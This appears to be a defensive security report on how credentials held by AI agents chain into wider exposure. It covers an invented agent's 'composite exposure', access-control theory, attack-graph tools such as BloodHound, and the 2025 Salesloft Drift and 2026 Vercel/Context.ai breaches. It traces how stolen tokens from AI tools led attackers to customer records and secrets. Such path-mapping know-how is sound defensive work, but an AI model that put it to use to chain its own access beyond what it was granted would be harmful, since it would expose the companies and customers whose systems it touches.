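The chat token still has a reach of 100 at the end because it can release unfinished code that the company's own engineers wrote. If the company moved those approvals out of chat as well, the composite exposure would fall to 570.

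The sum of separate reaches can be too high or too low. At first it was 20 too high because it counted one loss twice. If the repository token could also have read the secret store by itself, the sum would have risen to 11,670, while the composite exposure stayed at 6,150. After the company restricted the log role, the sum was 5,480 too low because it left out the joint rule. The second error is more dangerous because it makes an ineffective fix look successful.

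Removing one route to a secret reduces the composite exposure only if no other route remains, so the analyst should repeat the whole calculation after each proposed change. Subtracting 5,500 when the log role lost access to the secrets would have given the wrong answer.

### Whether someone can acquire a right

The theory behind this calculation is older than cloud services. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents access as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands change the table if certain rights are already in it. For example, the owner of a file can give another user the right to read it. The paper examines whether any sequence of commands could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it.

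They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system. Their proof constructs a set of access rules that simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of objects serves as the machine's memory, and commands create new objects when the machine needs more memory. A certain right appears in a new cell only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide, for every possible machine, whether that will happen.

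Despite this result, the question may still be answerable for a particular company. Harrison and colleagues note that an algorithm may exist for a restricted class of systems. In the take-grant model, someone with the "take" right over an account can acquire whatever rights that account has, much as the log role acquires the secrets in the store. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size.

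Monotonicity alone does not guarantee an answer. According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, the question remains undecidable even for systems that never remove rights, if a command can have two conditions. Joint rules are such commands. The calculation for the invented agent ends because its list of possible items is also finite and fixed in advance.

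A token that can create new accounts may violate this condition, because each new account might create another. The analyst can usually list "a new administrator account" once, since a second identical account reaches nothing more than the first. But if a rule requires approval from two different accounts, the list needs two new accounts, because an attacker who can create accounts could supply both approvals.

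Even with a finite list, the calculation can be slow if access can disappear. Harrison and colleagues showed that without commands that create objects, the question is decidable but probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The calculation is fast when the list is fixed and access can only grow, a property called monotonicity. Even specialists can assume monotonicity where it does not hold. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, traced an error in one of the 1976 proofs to that mistake.

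Harrison and colleagues also advise removing trusted users from the table before asking the question. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, because an owner can always give a file away. The engineer who approves the invented agent's code is a trusted user in this sense. The final figure of 670 depends on her not approving hostile code. If she approves releases without reading them, the composite exposure is still 6,150.

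### From attack graphs to identity snowballs

Security teams have long drawn chains of access as attack graphs, in which each path is a series of steps that leads to the attacker's goal. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) describes testers drawing them by hand on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). Their program represents every state the network could be in and searches for sequences of attacks that lead to a forbidden state.

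The number of states grows very quickly. On a small network, their program took two hours to produce a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections. Ammann and colleagues calculated that their own method would need at most 229 nodes for the same network, because it records each fact once instead of every combination of facts. For the invented agent, that means tracking eight items instead of up to 256 combinations of them. The saving depends on monotonicity, because without it the order in which an attacker gains access would matter.

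These programs mostly dealt with software flaws. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied attack chains that need only legitimate permissions. They introduced the term "identity snowball attack" for an attack that starts on one compromised computer and uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over other computers. The attacker then repeats the process with the accounts found on each new computer.

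Their graph uses four kinds of connection. A computer controls the accounts of people logged in to it, and an account can act with the rights of any group it belongs to. Accounts and groups control the computers they have administrator rights on. If Alice logs in to her desktop and belongs to a project group that administers a test computer, an attacker who takes over the desktop can reach the test computer. Removing Alice from the group breaks that path.

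Dunagan and colleagues applied this to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An attacker who compromised almost any machine could then compromise many others. They attribute this to an accumulation of decisions that were each reasonable on their own. For example, an administrator might give a large group access to a demonstration computer because nobody had yet chosen the presenter, and then forget to revoke that access. The invented agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Letting it fix code and letting it post in chat are each reasonable, but together the two permissions expose the customer database.

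### Choosing which routes to cut

Once the analyst has found the routes, the company must decide which changes to make. To test a set of changes, the analyst only has to remove the affected rules and repeat the calculation. Finding the smallest set that works is much harder. Sheyner and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The invented agent shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the company is considering three changes:

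- Removing the log role's access to secrets would take two days of work and block the route through the log role.
- Requiring an engineer to approve the agent's code would take six days and block the route through deployment.
- Requiring an engineer to release the two secrets in person, each time a program asks for them, would take seven days and block both routes.

Repeatedly choosing the change that blocks the most routes per day of work can take longer than necessary. The company would first remove the log role's access, which blocks one route in two days. It would then add approval for the agent's code, which is the faster way to block the remaining route. The two changes take eight days in total, and dropping either would leave a route open, but the in-person release alone would block both routes in seven days.

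With three possible changes, an analyst can check all eight combinations and avoid the mistake, but checking every combination is impossible with hundreds of changes. Jha and colleagues showed that the problem is equivalent to minimum hitting set, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from every group. Here, each group consists of the changes that would block one route. Their greedy algorithm, which makes the best-looking choice at each step, has provable bounds.

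*Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (2003) selects which of a network's starting conditions to remove, rather than which of the attacker's steps. For an agent, the starting conditions are the permissions and settings that the company controls. The company cannot directly stop an attacker from using an administrator's password, but it can stop a role from reading that password.

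A change that limits an attacker can also prevent legitimate work. Dunagan and colleagues built Heat-ray, a system that proposes a few changes at a time, asks an administrator to accept or reject each one, and uses the answers to estimate which other changes would be acceptable. Some changes were easy to accept, such as removing rights that an employee had kept from an earlier job, but others would have stopped people from working. In the organisation they studied, the accepted changes reduced the number of machines that could start a large snowball attack by 96%, and the process took a few hours of an administrator's time. The 96% figure is based on a map of possible attack routes in that one organisation, and the researchers did not measure how many real attacks the changes prevented.

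### BloodHound

BloodHound, made by the security firm SpecterOps, applies this kind of analysis to companies' access systems. It collects permissions and trust relationships, combines them into a graph, and shows the paths an attacker could follow. In a paper on gaps in identity security, SpecterOps (2025) uses Dunagan and colleagues' term to describe an attack by the group Storm-0501. The attackers repeatedly stole credentials until they controlled the victim's Windows network. They then reached the cloud by exploiting accounts that synchronise that network with Microsoft's cloud login service.

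SpecterOps argues that products for managing explicitly granted permissions could not have prevented this, because the route consisted of indirect relationships. The company sells an alternative to those products, so its judgement of them is not independent. But its point does hold for the invented agent, whose list of granted permissions does not show that it can delete the customer database.

In July 2026 SpecterOps announced a BloodHound extension for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Kohler (2026) writes in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* that the extension covers more than 20 types of resource and over 150 kinds of relationship. He describes an automated build program in a company's development account that has no direct access to production, the live system. The build program can, however, change the code of a small cloud program that runs under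 a more powerful role. That role can take on a deployment role in another account, and the deployment role can reach production. No single policy gives the build program access to production, but BloodHound shows the whole path and a point where it can be broken.

Another extension, still in preview, covers the identities of AI agents in Microsoft's systems. Kohler gives the example of an employee with few permissions who uses an agent built by a colleague. If the agent runs with the colleague's credentials, the employee may reach sensitive resources that she could not open herself. agent-bom's *Blast Radius* documents a smaller tool that starts from a known flaw in a software package, finds the MCP servers and agents that depend on it, and lists the credentials and tools an attacker could then use.

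These tools save a great deal of manual work, but they cover only relationships that someone has modeled. Kohler says that BloodHound can trace paths between platforms where the connecting relationships are "present and modeled". His list of supported platforms includes GitHub, AWS and several login systems, but no chat or payment service. An analyst studying the invented agent would have to add the approval command by hand, or the route through deployment would be missing.

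### Missing rules and outdated maps

A missing rule can only make the composite exposure too low. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, show how serious this can be. They set up 199 target machines in eight fictitious organisations, scanned them for software flaws, and gave the results to MulVAL, a well-known attack-graph program. They also had two teams of security specialists attack the machines for two days.

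The attackers compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classified as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classified as vulnerable. The authors mainly blame the scanner's errors and MulVAL's interpretation of the information about flaws, and see little reason to doubt the program's logic. The simulated employees clicked every link and opened every attachment, which made the test unusually favourable to the attackers in that respect.

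A map of permissions should be more accurate than a map of software flaws, since a company can export its permission settings directly from each service. The 29% is therefore not an estimate of how often a credential analysis will fail. But the settings do not include every rule. For example, the chat service's settings show that the agent can post messages, but not that another program treats one of those messages as an approval.

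To find missing rules, the analyst can check which other programs read, run or act on the things each credential can change. Suppose an engineer at the invented company mentions a scheduled job that released the latest code every Sunday night without approval, and nobody is sure whether it is still active. If it is, the repository token alone is enough to reach the deployment role, and the composite exposure is 6,150 even after the approval change.

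If nobody has confirmed a rule, the analyst should run the calculation both with and without it. The result is then "670 if the Sunday job is off, and 6,150 if it is on", which gives the company a reason to check the job. Leaving the rule out would treat a lack of information as evidence of safety.

Permissions also change after someone draws the map. Dunagan and colleagues collected login records over about a week, so their data could miss a rare login by a powerful administrator. At the invented company, an engineer investigating a fault might give the log role access to secrets again and forget to remove it. That change would raise the composite exposure from 670 to 6,150. An old map can also overstate exposure if it includes access that the company has since withdrawn. Repeating the calculation takes little time once the rules exist, so the company can do it whenever a permission changes.

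### Ranges for the losses

The loss figures are judgements, even when the list of routes is correct. The company can read the contract penalty of 50 from a document, but it has to guess how many customers would leave after losing their data. A single total of 6,150 doesn't show this difference, so the analyst can instead give each outcome a low, central and high estimate.

| Outcome | Low | Central | High |
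|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mailbox copied | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Code published and deleted | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Logs copied | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unfinished release causes outage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Customer database copied | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Customer database and backups deleted | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Payment fraud, including refunds | 300 | 500 | 900 |
| **Composite exposure** | **3,150** | **6,150** | **12,850** |

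The low estimate for the code assumes that engineers recover all their work from their own computers and the company pays only for the security review. The estimates for the logs and the outage are single figures because contracts fix both amounts.

After both changes, the database losses disappear and only capped refunds remain from the payment fraud, costing 20, or 30 if the daily cap resets at midnight. The composite exposure is between 370 and 980, with a central estimate of 670. Even the highest figure after the changes is well below the lowest before them, so the company can be confident that the changes are worthwhile without settling how much a stolen database would cost.

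Sometimes the ranges overlap. If the company could protect only the mailbox or the code, it could not use the estimates to choose between them, because both are 100 to 400. It could spend an afternoon finding out how much work engineers could recover from their own computers. The ranges are probably wider than necessary, because they are calculated as if every estimate were low at once or high at once.

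Widening the ranges does not make up for a missing rule. The range is 370 to 980 only if the Sunday job is off. If the job is on, the range is still 3,150 to 12,850, and the company should plan for that higher range until someone checks the job.

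## Salesloft Drift, 2025: credentials found inside customer records

In August 2025 attackers copied customer records from many companies and searched the text for passwords and keys. The companies kept these records in Salesforce, a service for managing sales and customer support. The attackers got in through Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors on companies' websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce systems. An analyst who listed such a token only as "can read customer records" would have left out the rule that reading the records could also give access to other services, because some records contained credentials for those services.

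### How the attackers reached the records

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's security page, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They searched it for secrets, downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' systems, without manipulating the chatbot at any stage.

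CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, later reported that the attackers had used personal access tokens there, but not how they obtained the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) traces the incident as one attack path, from GitHub through AWS to Salesforce and then to the secrets in the records. Any customer could have listed Drift's token and assumed that someone might steal it, even though none could have mapped the first half of that path, which ran through Salesloft's own systems.

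*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The attackers counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in customers' systems, then exported records in bulk. They then searched the exported data for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Larsen and colleagues judge that the main purpose of the theft was to collect credentials.

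Google told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", and this is the usual figure for the number of victims. Later press accounts often drop "potentially", but the attackers may have copied records from fewer organisations.

### What happened at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, published an unusually detailed account of the attack (Cloudflare, 2025). Visitors to its website could contact it through Drift. On the evening of 12 August, the attackers used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system and listed every type of record in it. The next evening they took a first batch of data from the support cases. On 14 August they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked Salesforce's limit on requests.

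On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

Cloudflare does not ask customers to put keys in support cases, but customers sometimes paste them in while troubleshooting. Cloudflare scanned the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. The scan looked for Cloudflare's own secrets, so the count excludes any AWS keys or other companies' passwords that customers had pasted. Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a case as compromised.

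### Whether the attackers used what they found

Google has confirmed that the attackers searched the stolen data for credentials. It warned that the right credentials "could" let them into the systems of victims and their clients (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025). The public evidence that the attackers entered those systems is weak.

Cloudflare saw the attackers test one of its customers' tokens on 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from, but it may have come from another Drift customer's records. The test shows that the attackers were trying out tokens, but not that any of them worked.

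Astrix Security's *Critical Update* describes an AWS account that probed for public storage buckets. Astrix, which sells protection for this kind of credential, thinks the attackers "likely" took the bucket names from Salesforce records. The requests were anonymous, so even a successful one would not have used a stolen key.

Foulger (2026), in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*, gives the strongest hint that the attackers later used credentials found in customer records. She mentions logs showing unusual changes to access keys, which suggested that the attackers were trying to keep control of compromised accounts. But she doesn't name a victim or connect the changes to a key from a customer record.

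Some commentators believe the Drift theft led to a second wave of break-ins. In November 2025 someone entered the Salesforce systems of Gainsight's customers using OAuth tokens issued to Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to CyberScoop. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft, and an executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) compared the two incidents to a Russian nesting doll. Red Hot Cyber's *Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports that the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have entered Gainsight by way of Drift. The Hacker News (2025) pointed out that the attackers' software identified itself to Salesforce by the same name in both campaigns.

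The ages of the tokens count against this account. Gainsight's chief technology officer, Parameswaran, writes that Mandiant received a file of 285 of the tokens from people who said they were the attackers. Gainsight's customers had issued the newest in August 2023, two years before the Drift theft. By late November 2025 only about 23% of the tokens remained in Gainsight's systems, so nobody could have copied the whole set from there that year. Mandiant could not find the source, and Gainsight's logs went back only one year. An old copy of the tokens might have been among the records stolen through Drift, but nobody has confirmed the attackers' claim that the two incidents are linked.

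### A support case as a secret store

The composite exposure includes a working credential that the attackers could read, whether or not they used it. For Drift's token, the calculation therefore needs this rule:

- With permission to read support cases, one can obtain every working credential that someone has pasted into them.

This rule is harder to notice than the equivalent rule for a purpose-built secret store. An administrator can list the contents of a secret store, and anyone who sees the permission "read secrets" will understand the danger. Nobody keeps a list of the keys in a support system. Its contents also change without anyone changing a permission, so the token can reach more as soon as a customer pastes in a key.

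The same rule could apply to the invented agent's mailbox token. Its reach is 200 (in thousands of dollars) because the company searched the mailbox and found no credentials. If the search had found the unrestricted payments key in an old message, the token's reach would be 700. The composite exposure after the company's two changes would rise from 670 to 1,150, because 500 in possible fraud would replace the 20 in capped refunds.

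The analyst should also record who can cancel each credential. Cloudflare could replace the 104 tokens itself because it had issued them. If a customer had pasted in an AWS key, Cloudflare could only have warned the customer and waited for them to cancel it.

### Estimating the link by scanning

A company can search its records for credentials before an attacker does. Larsen and colleagues recommend looking for the letters AKIA (which mark long-term AWS keys), Snowflake's web address, words such as "password" and "secret", and the addresses of company login pages. Cloudflare also searched for high-entropy text, in which the characters appear random, as they do in most keys.

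If there are too many records to scan at once, the company can begin with a random sample. Suppose it has 40,000 support cases, scans 1,000 of them, and finds working credentials in two. The best estimate is that 80 cases in total contain working credentials, but with only two hits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 290.

The records could still contain credentials even if the sample has none. If a fraction p of all cases contain a credential, the chance that a random sample of n cases misses every one is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n, which for a sample of 1,000 is 0.3%, or 120 of the 40,000 cases. A sample can show that the chaining rule is necessary, but the analyst should scan everything the token can read before dropping the rule.

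Scanners miss some credentials, and the company can measure how many by planting fake keys and passwords in copies of real cases. If the scanner finds eight out of ten fakes, the estimate of 80 cases should rise to 100.

An attacker can do more damage with one administrator's key than with a hundred read-only tokens, and a small sample of records will probably miss such a key. The sample is most useful for deciding how urgently to scan the rest. The company can check whether its own tokens still work, but it should ask the owners about other keys rather than try them. It should also protect the scan's results, because a list of working credentials is what the attackers wanted.

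### The worst case for Drift's token

With the results of a scan, Cloudflare could have written this statement before August 2025:

*With the Salesforce token that Drift holds, whoever controls Drift can copy the text of every support case within minutes, including about 100 working Cloudflare tokens; Cloudflare would find out only when Salesforce or Salesloft told it, perhaps weeks later, and could cancel the tokens but not recall the text.*

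This is close to what happened, except that Cloudflare found out sooner and has seen no misuse of the tokens. The statement may be too narrow, because the attackers could also count accounts and contacts, and they ran a query for employees' names, email addresses and phone numbers. They did not take the files attached to cases, but the token may still have given them access. A careful analyst would have included the attachments unless a test had shown that the token could not open them.

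### Detection and revocation

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days after the export |
|---|---|---:|
| 12 August | Attackers first log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system | −5 |
| 17 August | Attackers export the support cases | 0 |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens | 3 |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | 6 |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare replaces the 104 tokens | 9–12 |
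| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers | 16 |

Salesloft announced that it had detected a problem and revoked the connections on the same day, so most of the delay was in detection. By then the attackers had been using the tokens for 12 days. Revoking the connections prevented further exports, but the credentials in text that the attackers had already copied remained usable until someone replaced them. At Cloudflare, that took at least nine days from the export.

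An earlier alarm might have reduced Cloudflare's loss, because the attackers took some case data on 13 August but did not run the bulk export until four days later. Other customers had less time. Foulger describes a case in which the attackers logged in, started an export and sent a deletion request within a minute. Security software from Darktrace, her employer, suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm. At that speed, limiting what the token can read protects more than an alarm that someone has to act on.

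The first revocation was also incomplete. The attackers had stolen tokens for Drift Email as well, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. But on 20 August Salesloft said that the problem affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates Salesloft's wider warning, that all Drift connections could be affected, to 27 August. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce system was untouched but that one of its mailboxes had been exposed. A company that holds tokens for dozens of services is more likely to miss some when it revokes them.

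Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but each API key belonged to an account at another provider.

The breach did have some limits. The Drift Email tokens gave access only to the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Mandiant found that Drift's systems were separate from Salesloft's main product, where it saw only limited reconnaissance.

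At Cloudflare, the attackers used internet addresses outside the known set that Drift used for legitimate requests. If Salesforce had accepted the token only from Drift's addresses, it would have rejected their logins. That restriction works against someone who steals a token and uses it elsewhere, but it would not necessarily stop an attacker who sends requests from inside Drift's own cloud environment. These attackers had also entered that environment, so the worst-case statement for the token would stay the same.

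## Vercel, 2026: from an AI tool's Google access to customer secrets

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, announced that an attacker had copied some of its customers' secrets. The attacker began at Context.ai, which made an AI office assistant and held an OAuth token for one Vercel employee's Google account. Unlike Drift's customers, who had chosen to install Drift, Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so no one could have found the token from a list of Vercel's suppliers.

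Two company statements outline the incident. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), dated 19 April, covers the theft of the token and its use against Google Workspace, Google's mail, file and calendar service for companies. The bulletin from Vercel (2026), which closed the incident on 16 October, traces the attack from there to the employee's Vercel account, then an internal environment, and finally customers' environment variables. An environment variable is a named setting that a hosting service passes to a program, such as a database's address or password.

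| What the attacker used | Intended purpose | What it allowed | What the companies confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Context.ai's AWS environment | Run the office assistant | Copy users' OAuth tokens | The intrusion; they call the token theft "likely" |
| Employee's OAuth token | Let AI agents work in the employee's applications | Take over the Google Workspace account | The takeover, but not the exact scopes |
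| Link between the Google and Vercel accounts | Undisclosed, possibly single sign-on | Enter the employee's Vercel account | The entry, but not the method |
| Employee's Vercel account | The employee's job | Reach an internal environment and decrypt variables | The result, but not the steps between |
| Customers' variables | Connect customers' programs to other services | Possibly enter those services | The exposure, but no later use |

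### How Context.ai lost the token

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The launch text on Product Hunt's *Context* page says the suite could connect to Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, Notion and more than 40 other tools. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the product down. It concluded only in April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens too.

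Shutting down the product did not by itself revoke the stolen tokens. Neither company has said when the attacker first used the Vercel employee's token, so it is unclear whether revoking every token in March would have prevented the breach.

The companies have not explained how the intruder got into Context.ai either. The usual account comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock collects data stolen by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from a computer. It found that an infostealer had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February, after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services.

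Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this infection let the attacker in, because it is the only one on record for Context.ai and came about a month before the intrusion. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but the logins Hudson Rock names do not include one for AWS, and its database may be missing other infections. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin, but the statement of 19 April doesn't mention malware.

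### How broad the Google access was

Context.ai writes that the employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The phrase suggests broad access, but it describes only what the employee clicked and does not name the scopes. *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* (iTnews, 2026) refers to "deployment-level" Google scopes, which neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's bulletin mentions.

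The role of Context.ai's Chrome extension in the breach is unclear. The security firm OX Security believes the breach began when the Vercel employee installed it. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that Jaime Blasco of the security firm Nudge Security examined the extension, which Google had removed from its store on 27 March. The extension requested read access to the user's Google Drive files.

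However, the extension's request had a different application ID from the one Vercel published as a sign of compromise. The two IDs share a prefix, which Blasco used to identify Context.ai before the companies named it, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). The extension therefore helps identify who made the compromised application, but its Drive permission does not establish what the stolen token could do.

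An analyst at Vercel could have looked up the scopes in Google's admin console. Without that information, it is safest to assume that "Allow All" included permission to read and send mail.

### Single sign-on as a chaining rule

Single sign-on lets an employee use one work account to log in to many services. When she opens the company's bug tracker, for example, the tracker sends her to Google. Google confirms who she is, and the tracker lets her in without a separate password. Companies like this arrangement because they can manage logins in one place, but it adds a rule to the calculation:

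- With control of a work account, one can obtain its owner's login at every service that accepts that account.

Vercel says that control of the employee's Google account "enabled" access to their Vercel account, which fits this rule but doesn't prove that the attacker used single sign-on. Trend Micro points out that the attacker might instead have found a password in the employee's mail or files, or gone through another connected tool. Some services also let users sign in through a link emailed to the account's address.

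The rule applies once an attacker controls the Google account, which is more than an OAuth token normally gives. An attacker cannot log in to Vercel with a token for reading Drive files. Google issues a separate proof of identity for each application, and Vercel should reject one issued to Context.ai. Vercel says the attacker used the access from Context.ai to take over the Google account, but does not explain how. The analyst therefore needs another rule for the step from token to account, and whether that rule applies depends on the token's scopes. Permission to read email is often enough to take over accounts on other services, because password resets arrive by email.

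A second login step can turn single sign-on into a joint rule. If the bug tracker also requires a code from the employee's phone, the attacker needs both the work account and the phone. This only helps if the tracker requires the code after a Google login. The analyst should test this, because some services require a code only when a user logs in with a password.

Recovering the work account may not end the intrusion either, because an attacker who has already logged in to the bug tracker may stay logged in after Google locks the account. Okta (2025) lists logging users out of all applications as a separate function from single sign-on. A company that has only single sign-on must end the sessions one service at a time.

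Requiring an engineer's approval reduced the invented agent's composite exposure to $670,000, but a single grant can undo that reduction. Suppose the engineer connects the agent to her work account to arrange her meetings and gives it full access to her mail. If the deployment service sends password resets to that address and requires nothing else, an attacker who controls the agent can reset her password and approve the agent's code. The composite exposure then returns to at least $6.15 million, although nobody has changed the repository token or the approval rule.

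### From one employee to many customers

Vercel has disclosed the least about the part of the attack that took place inside its own systems. Vercel says the attacker "pivoted" from the employee's account into an environment and then "maneuvered through systems" until they could list and decrypt variables. CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that the company declined to answer questions and did not fully explain how the attacker reached customers' credentials.

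The public record does not show whether the employee's account could always decrypt customers' variables or the attacker gained that ability while moving between Vercel's systems. In the first case, Vercel needed to narrow the account's permissions. In the second, it needed to break the path between its systems, which is the remedy that SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) recommends.

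Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the attacker "got further access" by listing the non-sensitive variables, according to Help Net Security. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover* interprets this to mean that the attacker used secrets in the variables to move deeper into Vercel. The last step described in Vercel's bulletin is the decryption of the variables, so OX Security's interpretation remains an inference.

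Vercel has never published the number of affected customers. It first described them as a "limited subset" and in late April found a few more affected accounts. Trend Micro initially reported that secrets were exposed across the whole platform, then corrected this on 21 April to say that the exposure was limited to teams whose access the attacker had compromised.

A seller using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters asked for $2 million for the alleged data. An analyst at Google called the seller a likely imposter, and The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reports that the group denied involvement. The seller's claims to hold source code and database keys are therefore poor evidence of how far the attacker got.

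Vercel also publishes Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, and a malicious change to it could have affected far more people than the theft of the variables did. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel confirmed that nobody had tampered with its packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Vercel has not said whether the attacker could have changed them.

Attackers had at least one other route to the same kind of secret. CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems* reports that Vercel and its partners searched nearly a petabyte of logs. Rauch said that attackers had also been spreading malware to steal keys to Vercel accounts, and using those keys to list non-sensitive variables rapidly. An attacker with a customer's own key would not need Context.ai or a Vercel employee, so blocking Context.ai would not have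 protected those customers.

No company has confirmed a break-in that used the copied secrets. The best hint of one is a report by a Vercel customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, described by Trend Micro. OpenAI warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that one of his API keys had leaked. He said the key existed only in Vercel, though nobody has independently checked this. OpenAI usually sends such warnings when it finds a key somewhere public, so the warning suggests that the key had left Vercel, but it does not show that anybody used it.

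### Readable and unreadable variables

By default, people with access to a Vercel project could read a variable's value after it was saved. If a customer marked the variable "sensitive", they could replace the value but not view it. The Record quoted Vercel as saying in April that it had no evidence that the attacker had accessed sensitive values. The compromised variables were those that, in the bulletin's words, "decrypt to plaintext".

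Vercel encrypted both kinds of variable. Rauch said that it encrypts all customer variables in storage, although Trend Micro cites him when it describes the readable ones as unencrypted. Such encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against someone who requests the value through an account that may view it, because Vercel's software decrypts it for them. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, the service can decrypt sensitive values only during builds, when it prepares a customer's program to run.

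The incident resembles an experiment because one attacker reached a platform with two storage designs, one that left values readable and one that did not. All the exposed values came from the readable design, as one would expect if the other design worked. This supports excluding unreadable values when an analyst lists what a viewing permission can reach.

It is weaker evidence than an experiment, though, because Vercel did not assign variables to the two designs at random. Customers who marked their secrets as sensitive may also have been more careful with their accounts, and the attacker may never have reached those accounts. Suppose one customer in ten used the sensitive setting and the attacker reached 20 customers at random. Even if the setting did nothing, there would be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 had used it. Vercel has not published the figures needed to do this calculation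 for the actual incident.

The attacker may also have ignored sensitive values because the readable ones were easier to take. If so, the design redirected this attacker, but the incident doesn't show whether it would stop someone determined to get past it. Vercel's "no evidence" statement also depends on what its logs record. The final bulletin omits the April sentence about sensitive values, but Vercel gives no reason and has not withdrawn the claim, so the omission should not count as evidence either way.

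Trunk, a Vercel customer that makes tools for software developers, replaced every credential it had stored in Vercel, even those marked sensitive, according to its *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026). This was sensible if replacing a few extra keys was less trouble than being wrong about the logs.

### Other ways to reach an unreadable value

An unreadable variable still has to be available to the customer's program. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, which describes a later version of the same design, says that a secret "remains available to your deployments". Someone who can change and deploy the program can make it send the secret out, as the invented agent could with its repository and chat tokens. The analyst needs two rules:

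- With permission to view a project's variables, one can obtain every readable secret in them.
- With permission to deploy code to a project, one can obtain every secret that the code receives, readable or not.

Vercel advised customers to look for unexpected deployments, which would help them find an attacker using the second rule.

Build logs can also expose secrets, because a program may print its settings during the build. In July, Healey (2026) announced in *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values* that Vercel would hide the values of sensitive environment variables in these logs if the values were at least 32 characters long. A shorter database password could still appear.

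A secret marked as sensitive can also be exposed through a readable copy stored elsewhere. Vercel's *Sensitive Environment Variables*, an older guide, says that customers could not mark variables for the development environment as sensitive. According to a Vercel lesson, developers needed readable copies to run programs on their own computers. If a developer used the same payment key for development and for the live site, anyone who could read the development copy would have the live key, even if the live copy was unreadable.

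Vercel has changed much of this. In April, its command-line tool began marking new variables for live sites as sensitive unless the user opted out. By late August, according to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, customers had to choose between "Config" variables, which stay readable, and "Secret" variables, which do not. Secrets now work in development too, and a team can require the live site to use a different value.

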